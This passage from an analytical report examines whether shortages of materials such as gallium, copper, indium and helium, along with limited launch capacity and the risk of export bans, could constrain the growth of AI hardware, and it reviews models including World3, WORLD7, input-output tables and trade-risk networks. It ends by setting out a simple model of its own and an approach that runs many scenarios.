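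Putting data centres in orbit would not relieve a shortage of chips. If Starmind's satellites lasted five years, SpaceX would need 35 gigawatts of new chips a year just to replace the old ones, while all the data centres built in 2025 added about 20 gigawatts. A blockade of Taiwan would stop Starmind just as it would stop data centres on the ground.

Recyclers could never recover the metals in these satellites, because operators usually let satellites in low orbits burn up at the end of their lives. If a million 4-tonne satellites each lasted five years, 800,000 tonnes of material would burn up every year. SpaceX would also have to avoid the solar cells grown on germanium that many spacecraft use, because one megawatt of them contains about two tonnes of germanium and the world refines only a few hundred tonnes a year. Silicon cells need no germanium, but they need more area to produce the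 same power.

Rocket launches would become a new bottleneck. To meet its last deadline, SpaceX might have to launch 250,000 satellites a year, weighing about a million tonnes in total. If each Starship carried 100 tonnes, that would take 27 flights a day. Starship is not ready for this. The Los Angeles Times reports that SpaceX recently caught a returning ship at its launch pad, but the booster had exploded the day before. Aaron Boley, an astronomer at the University of British Columbia, told KALW that putting a tonne into orbit takes 10 to 30 tonnes of fuel, much of which could end up as exhaust in the upper atmosphere. At that rate, a million tonnes of satellites would need 10 to 30 million tonnes of fuel a year.

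Until they have rockets of their own, other companies that move data centres to orbit to escape the grid would depend on SpaceX, a competitor, for launches. Dina (2026), in *Starcloud raised $250mn for orbital AI data centres*, warns that Starcloud will have trouble booking launches after SpaceX retires its Falcon 9 rocket in 2028. The start-up Cowboy Space plans to avoid this problem by building its own rocket, which would carry five racks of Nvidia chips, according to Newcomer's *The New Space Race*.

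## Modelling materials, politics and AI growth together

A shortage of one material can change the demand for another. Replacing copper data cables with optical fibre takes more gallium for lasers, and motors without rare-earth magnets take more copper. A blockade of Taiwan would lower the demand for many metals at once, because few companies would build data centres without chips to put in them. Predicting which limit AI would reach first therefore requires a model that includes materials, trade, politics and AI together. Existing models each cover part of this.

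### World3 and its recalibration

World3, the model behind *The Limits to Growth*, tracks stocks such as people and factories, and the flows that increase or reduce them. Two feedback loops drive growth in the model. A larger population has more children, and more industrial capital produces more output to invest. Limited farmland, pollution and a single stock of non-renewable resources constrain this growth. As the resource stock shrinks, obtaining resources takes more capital, which leaves less for factories and farms.

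In the "business as usual" run, resource depletion ends growth, and then industry, food supply and population collapse. A second run has twice the resources and more recycling, but pollution causes the collapse instead. Only a run in which people deliberately stabilise population, production and resource use avoids a collapse.

*Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2023) fitted the 2005 version of World3 to the past 50 years by varying 35 parameters and keeping the values that brought the model closest to eight sets of data, including population, industrial production and carbon dioxide concentration. The combined error was 18% lower than in the business-as-usual scenario. The recalibrated model still collapses between 2024 and 2030 because resources run down.

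That date deserves little trust. The fit improved mainly for industrial output, services and pollution. For non-renewable resources, which cause the collapse, the error rose from 0.70 to 0.76. The resource data also cover only fossil fuels, not metals. One fitted value, read literally, puts an impossible 102% of working-age people in the labour force. Nebel and colleagues warn against relying on the timing of the peak, and consider the model's relationships valid only while growth continues.

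Critics have said since the 1970s that World3 rests on too little data. Its defenders can now compare it with 50 years of data, but Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Global Systems Today*, point out that its measures of resources and pollution are hard to check. The comparisons also give different results. Nebel and colleagues find that business as usual fits slightly better than the run with doubled resources. Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, found that the two closest runs both show growth stopping within about a decade, but that only one of them ends in collapse, caused by pollution. The data so far are not enough to tell whether a collapse is coming or what would cause it.

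Economists object that World3 underestimates human ingenuity and the effect of high prices. Its defenders reply that doubling the model's resources did not prevent a collapse, and the 2005 version added technology that adapts to problems. That addition partly answers Crawford's complaint that World3 left out continuing technical progress. But the model still has no prices to encourage people to find more metal or use less.

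Other critics say that World3's results change too much when its parameters change slightly. Defenders answer that the general pattern matters more than any single value, and Nebel and colleagues got a collapse from every starting point they tried. But all those runs used the same equations, so they cannot show that the equations are right.

World3's main weakness for modelling AI growth is that it lumps all resources and all countries together. It cannot represent a world with plenty of iron and no gallium, or a government that refuses to export. Earth4All, a newer model created for the fiftieth anniversary of *The Limits to Growth*, divides the world into regions and includes social tension.

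### Separate metals with prices

WORLD7 and its predecessor WORLD6, which produced the gallium and copper projections described earlier, treat each metal separately. In WORLD6, as described in *The WORLD Model Development and The Integrated Assessment* (Sverdrup and Koca, 2018), a metal's price rises when little of it is available on the market. The higher price increases mining and recycling and reduces the amount that customers buy. The model projects that the supply of most metals will peak around the middle of this century.

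WORLD7 covers about 50 metals and links each by-product to the metals it comes with. Sverdrup, van Allen and Haraldsson (2024), in *Modeling Indium Extraction, Supply, Price, Use and Recycling 1930–2200*, applied it to indium, which can replace gallium in some lasers. They estimated the extractable amount as

$$U=\sum_h M_h\,c_h\,y_h$$

where $M_h$ is the amount of host metal $h$ that miners can extract, $c_h$ is the indium that comes with each tonne of it, and $y_h$ is the fraction they can recover. Zinc, for example, comes with about 267,000 tonnes of indium, of which 61%, or 163,000 tonnes, is recoverable. Copper, lead, silver and tin bring the total to 312,000 tonnes.

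This would last over 300 years at the 2022 output of about 950 tonnes a year. Yet in the model, indium production peaks between 2025 and 2030, mainly because too few refineries can recover it. That forecast may soon prove wrong. The combined refined output of China, South Korea and Japan rose from about 800 tonnes in 2022 to 1,005 tonnes in 2025, and China could keep adding recovery equipment, as it did for gallium.

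Sverdrup and colleagues criticise simpler models that multiply future production by the amount of metal in each product, because they leave out the effect of prices. Most forecasts of AI's copper demand have this weakness. WORLD7 accounts for prices but treats the world as a single market, so it cannot show what happens when one country's buyers are cut off.

### Input-output tables and trade networks

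Input-output tables, which Binder used to calculate growth rates, can also show how a stoppage spreads from one industry to the next. Each table describes only one year. *Forecasting the propagation of pandemic shocks with a dynamic input-output model* (Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues, 2022) adds inventories and changes in labour and consumption. In this model, a factory whose supplier closes can keep working until its stock runs out. During the pandemic, the model accurately forecast the fall in British output in the second quarter of 2020.

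*In and out of lockdown* (Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues, 2021) compared the team's May 2020 forecasts with what happened. The original model predicted total output about as well as versions built with hindsight. The results depended heavily on how many inputs a factory could do without and how much stock it held. Output multipliers, a common measure of how much one industry's production affects the rest, were "only mildly useful" for predicting the damage.

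The effect of a shortage also depends on how suppliers share out scarce goods, as Pichler and Farmer (2021) found in *Modeling simultaneous supply and demand shocks in input-output networks*. Suppose an export ban removes 45% of a country's gallium supply, and AI hardware normally uses 11% of the total. Makers of AI hardware lose 45% of their gallium if suppliers cut every customer by the same percentage, but none if suppliers serve them first.

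*Input Output Tables as Sufficient Statistics* (2026) reports that a single input-output table, with data on population and unemployment, produced one-year GDP forecasts as good as those of major institutions. This result challenges the view that such tables need much extra information to make forecasts. But a good GDP forecast provides little information about a material as cheap as gallium.

Network models follow trade between countries instead. Klimek, Obersteiner and Thurner (2015), in *Systemic trade risk of critical resources*, mapped the trade in 71 minerals from 2000 to 2012. They calculated the risk that country $j$ takes on by buying a mineral from country $i$ as

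$$V_{ij}=\left(1-\frac{p_i}{100}\right)\frac{M_{ij}}{\sum_i M_{ij}}$$

where $p_i$ is the seller's political stability on a scale from 0 to 100 and $M_{ij}$ is the value of the trade. If a country buys 60% of a mineral from a seller with a score of 80 and 40% from one with a score of 30, its direct risk is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7, or 0.40. Klimek and colleagues then added the risks that sellers inherit from their own suppliers, and multiplied the result by the buyer's dependence on imports. They call this measure TradeRisk.

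Minerals with higher TradeRisk had more volatile prices. The correlation was 0.71 for the European Union and 0.58 for the United States, so TradeRisk statistically accounted for about half of the variation in volatility between minerals in the EU and a third in the US. Much of the correlation remained after Klimek and colleagues allowed for the risk from direct suppliers, so indirect suppliers mattered too. Minerals produced as by-products had some of the highest risks.

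A correlation with price swings does not show that TradeRisk can predict a ban. Political stability measures the danger of unrest, but a government that is secure at home can still stop exports to a rival. The method also does not estimate how long a factory could keep running on its stocks, which was crucial during the helium shortage.

### Growth models with bottleneck tasks

Economists have modelled how AI could speed up growth until it meets work that computers cannot do. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, divides work into cognitive and physical tasks, and assumes that an hour of physical work needs ten million times as much computation as an hour of cognitive work. In an example where computing power grows about 22% a year, computers can do all the cognitive work after 11.5 years and all the physical work after 92.

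Those dates mean little because Bara uses rough, illustrative numbers and the example appears to contain an error. It starts with $10^{22}$ operations a year, although the estimate it draws on is $10^{22}$ a second. With the per-second figure, computers could do the physical work after about six years.

The model is more useful for showing how a bottleneck affects growth. Bara calculates output as

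$$Y=X_c^{0.5}X_p^{0.5}$$

where $X_c$ is cognitive work and $X_p$ is physical work. If physical work stays constant and cognitive work grows 20% a year, output still grows by about 10%, because more thinking partly makes up for the lack of hands. If every product instead needs a fixed amount of physical work, output cannot grow at all. Materials raise the same question. Better software can make up for a shortage of servers to some extent, but it can't replace the gallium in a power supply that somebody has already designed.

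### A small model of hardware output

A simple model can combine the useful parts of these approaches. It starts by assuming that existing designs need fixed amounts of each material. The output of AI hardware is then

$$H=\min_i\frac{A_i}{m_i}$$

where $A_i$ is the amount of input $i$ available to hardware makers and $m_i$ is its material intensity per unit of hardware. If there is enough copper for 12 million servers but enough gallium for only 8 million, manufacturers can make 8 million.

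**Buffer stocks.** Let $S_i$ be the supply that arrives in a month and $B_i$ the stock at the start of it. Makers can use both, so $A_i=S_i+B_i$, and next month's stock is

$$B_i^{\text{next}}=B_i+S_i-m_iH$$

A cutoff therefore reduces output only after the stock has run down.

**Lead times.** New capacity this year depends on what companies decided to build $L_i$ years ago. If $K_i$ is capacity, $d_i$ is the share that closes each year and $N_i$ is the capacity that companies start building, then

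$$K_i(t+1)=(1-d_i)K_i(t)+N_i(t-L_i)$$

*Scarcity of Minerals and Metals* (Pruyt, 2010) gives a rule for $N_i$, in which companies start new mines when extraction is profitable and existing capacity is too small. In its generic model, the price is five times as high when supply is half of demand, and new capacity takes five years to build. An example run has temporary shortages at first and a lasting gap later, as extraction becomes more expensive. Recycling then grows, and a substitute gradually replaces some of the mined metal.

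**By-product links.** A by-product's supply cannot exceed what its host metal brings with it. If refineries process $P_h$ tonnes of the host metal, with $c$ tonnes of by-product per tonne, and can recover a fraction $y$, then

$$S_i\le\min(K_i,\;y\,c\,P_h)$$

For gallium, adding equipment raises $K_i$ until it reaches the second limit, after which only better recovery or more aluminium production helps.

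**Substitution.** Each year $m_i$ falls by a certain percentage as designs improve. A high price makes it fall faster, but only after engineers have had time to redesign and test the product. The model also needs a minimum for $m_i$, since some parts will always need a little of the material.

**Export bans.** If a country normally buys a share $x$ of its supply from the government that imposes a ban, and a fraction $\lambda$ of that share still arrives through other countries, its supply becomes

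$$S_i^{\text{ban}}=S_i\,[1-x(1-\lambda)]$$

The American gallium ban shows why $\lambda$ matters, since imports of the metal rose while it was in force.

More hardware gives engineers more computing power to find ore, improve recovery and design products that need less metal. The model should therefore let $H$ increase $y$, reduce $m_i$ and shorten some lead times. But better AI is also more profitable, which increases demand for hardware.

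### When AI would use a whole supply

Even part of this model gives useful results. Let $f$ be AI's present share of a material's supply, $g$ the yearly growth of hardware, $s$ the yearly fall in material intensity and $r$ the yearly growth of supply. If these rates stay constant, AI would need the whole supply after

$$T=\frac{\ln(1/f)}{\ln\left(\dfrac{(1+g)(1-s)}{1+r}\right)}$$

years. Suppose hardware grows 30% a year, material intensity falls 10% and supply grows 3%. AI's share then grows by a factor of 1.3 × 0.9 / 1.03, or about 1.136, each year. If it starts at 2%, like copper in the IEA's estimate for 2030, it reaches 100% in about 31 years. If it starts at 11%, like gallium, it takes about 17.

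| Hardware growth | Fall in intensity | Supply growth | Years from 2% | Years from 11% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 3% | 31 | 17 |
| 30% | None | 3% | 17 | 9 |
| 30% | 10% | 6% | 40 | 22 |
| 30% | 15% | 3% | 56 | 31 |
| 100% | 10% | 3% | 7 | 4 |
| 100% | 15% | 6% | 8 | 5 |

If AI hardware grows 30% a year, cutting material intensity by 15% a year instead of 10% gains 14 to 25 years, while supply growth of 6% a year instead of 3% gains 5 to 9. If hardware doubles every year, both improvements together gain only about a year. To keep AI's share of supply constant, material intensity would have to fall 21% a year with 30% hardware growth and 49% a year with annual doubling.

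Hardware growth would slow once AI used the whole supply, but it need not stop. If supply kept growing 3% a year and material intensity kept falling 10%, hardware could still grow by 1.03/0.9 − 1, or about 14% a year. Growth would slow to 3% only when designers could not reduce material intensity any further, and it would stop only if supply also stopped growing.

AI would also have to take the material from other users long before it reached 100% of supply. Pruyt assumes a 10% price rise reduces demand by about 2%. In the model, a substitute replaces the material once its price is about five times as high. If other users responded to price in this way and their demand otherwise grew as fast as supply, a fivefold price would reduce their use by 28%. That would leave AI with 29% of the supply if it had started at 2%, or 36% if it had started at 11%. In the first row of the table, AI would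 need those shares after about 21 and 9 years respectively, so the simple calculation would fail by then.

Lead times determine whether suppliers respond soon enough. At the growth rates in the first row, a company that began looking for copper when AI used 2% of it would open its mine 17 years later, when AI used 17%. AI's share of gallium would rise only from 11% to 16% in the three years a refinery took to install gallium equipment. Suppliers with long lead times therefore need a forecast of AI's growth, while those with short ones can mostly respond to the current price.

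AI's help with design could delay the limit or bring it closer. If it made material intensity fall 15% a year instead of 10%, a 2% share would take 56 years to reach 100%. But if cheaper and better hardware also raised hardware growth from 30% to 40%, the share would reach 100% in 27 years, sooner than without AI's help.

### Can political decisions be modelled?

In 1945 the economist Albert Hirschman argued that a country can turn trade into political power when its partner depends on the trade more than it does. Akimitsu traces later work that develops this idea, including a 2026 model in which a powerful state combines threats across several economic relationships. In the small model, a simple version would set $q$, the chance of a ban in a given year, as

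$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q}=a+b\,G-c\,R+d\,E$$

Here $G$ is the harm to the buyer, $R$ is the harm the seller expects from lost sales and retaliation, and $E$ measures the buyer's recent restrictions on the seller. The constants $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ would have to be estimated from past disputes. Mutual dependence makes a ban less likely by raising $R$, and a stockpile does so by lowering $G$.

The history of gallium partly fits this equation. China could do considerable harm while giving up few sales, and it imposed its ban the day after new American restrictions, which supports including $E$. But it did not restrict exports until 2023, years after most Western producers had closed, so dependence made a ban possible without determining when it would happen.

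Governments also respond to what other governments expect. If a model predicts a ban and buyers build stockpiles, the ban may become pointless, and the model will look wrong even if the warning was justified. Leaders' personal decisions matter too. China suspended its gallium ban after the Chinese and American presidents met, and no equation based on trade figures could have predicted the result of that meeting.

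Modest errors in $q$ change the forecast greatly. If the chance of a ban is 2% a year, the chance of at least one in ten years is 18%. At 10% a year it is 65%, and at 20% it is 89%. There are too few comparable cases to choose confidently between these yearly chances. A model can therefore estimate the effects of a ban, and which countries have most to gain from one, far better than it can predict when a ban will come. It should include bans of different lengths as scenarios, and use $q$ only to show how much the results depend on its value.

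### Data and tests

Getting the data for these models is harder than writing the equations, partly because much of it belongs to companies that have good reasons to keep it secret.

| Data needed | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Material in each unit of hardware | Estimates for copper range from 4 to 66 tonnes per megawatt |
| Months of stock, by company | Chipmakers rarely disclose how much gas or metal they hold |
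| Lead time for each stage of a project | Averages leave out projects that never open |
| Response of supply and demand to price | Pruyt's values are illustrative, not measurements |
| Time to test a substitute | Companies may not start until after a shortage begins |
| Trade routes and final users | China recorded six times as many server imports from Malaysia as Malaysia recorded exports |
| Export bans and threats | Records must include the threats that governments did not carry out |

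A model with this many adjustable numbers can reproduce almost any past event, so the better test is an event its builders did not use to set those numbers. They could fit the model to the rare-earth quotas of 2010 and the gallium controls of 2023, then test it on the magnet shortage of 2025 and the helium shortage of 2026. For helium, they would enter the halt in Qatar and the stocks held beforehand, but nothing that happened afterwards.

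To pass, the model would have to predict that prices tripled and some laboratories ran short while chip production held up. A model that divided the shortage equally would fail, because it would predict that chipmakers lost about 30% of their helium. The US Geological Survey's gallium model predicted far too small a rise in prices, which shows why such tests are necessary.

The builders should also compare their forecasts with a simple rule, such as assuming that next year's output will equal this year's. Passing one test would prove little, since a model might predict stable chip production only because it underestimated the loss of helium. It should also predict prices, stocks and trade routes correctly. The tests should include disputes that caused no shortage, or the model could score well by predicting a shortage every time.

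### Why many runs are better than one forecast

Better data would not remove all the uncertainty. Pruyt uses the term deep uncertainty for situations where experts do not know or cannot agree on how a system works, how likely different values are, or which outcomes are desirable. All three apply here. Economists disagree about whether better software can make up for scarce hardware, nobody knows the chance of a ban, and a government may care more about its own supply than about AI's growth worldwide.

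Pruyt therefore recommends running many versions of a model instead of making one version more detailed. For example, $T$ can be calculated for every combination of three values for hardware growth (15%, 30% and 100%), three for the yearly fall in material intensity (0%, 10% and 20%) and three for supply growth (1%, 3% and 10%), which gives 27 versions.

AI needs the whole supply within 25 years in 12 of the 27 runs if it starts from a 2% share, and in 16 if it starts from 11%. In the fastest run from 2%, this happens in less than six years, while in several runs AI's share falls and never reaches the limit. These counts are not probabilities, because there is no evidence that the 27 combinations are equally likely. The assumed growth rate matters most. All nine runs with yearly doubling reach the limit within 25 years from either starting share, but with 15% growth, none do from 2% and only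 two do from 11%.

A full study would also vary the equations. It should compare versions in which software can replace scarce hardware, as in Bara's formula, with versions in which it cannot. It should also compare giving AI companies priority for scarce materials with dividing the shortage equally. Pruyt's tests suggest including the price of the substitute and government-funded mining capacity, since both can change the pattern of shortages over time.

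Governments could then choose policies that work reasonably well in most of the runs. A stockpile helps during a sudden ban at almost any growth rate, but if AI's demand doubles every year, the stockpile soon covers far fewer months of use. Recovery equipment at existing refineries helps with both bans and growing demand if it is ready in time. A new copper mine is riskier because it may open after buyers have switched to aluminium, although it could be very valuable if they have not.
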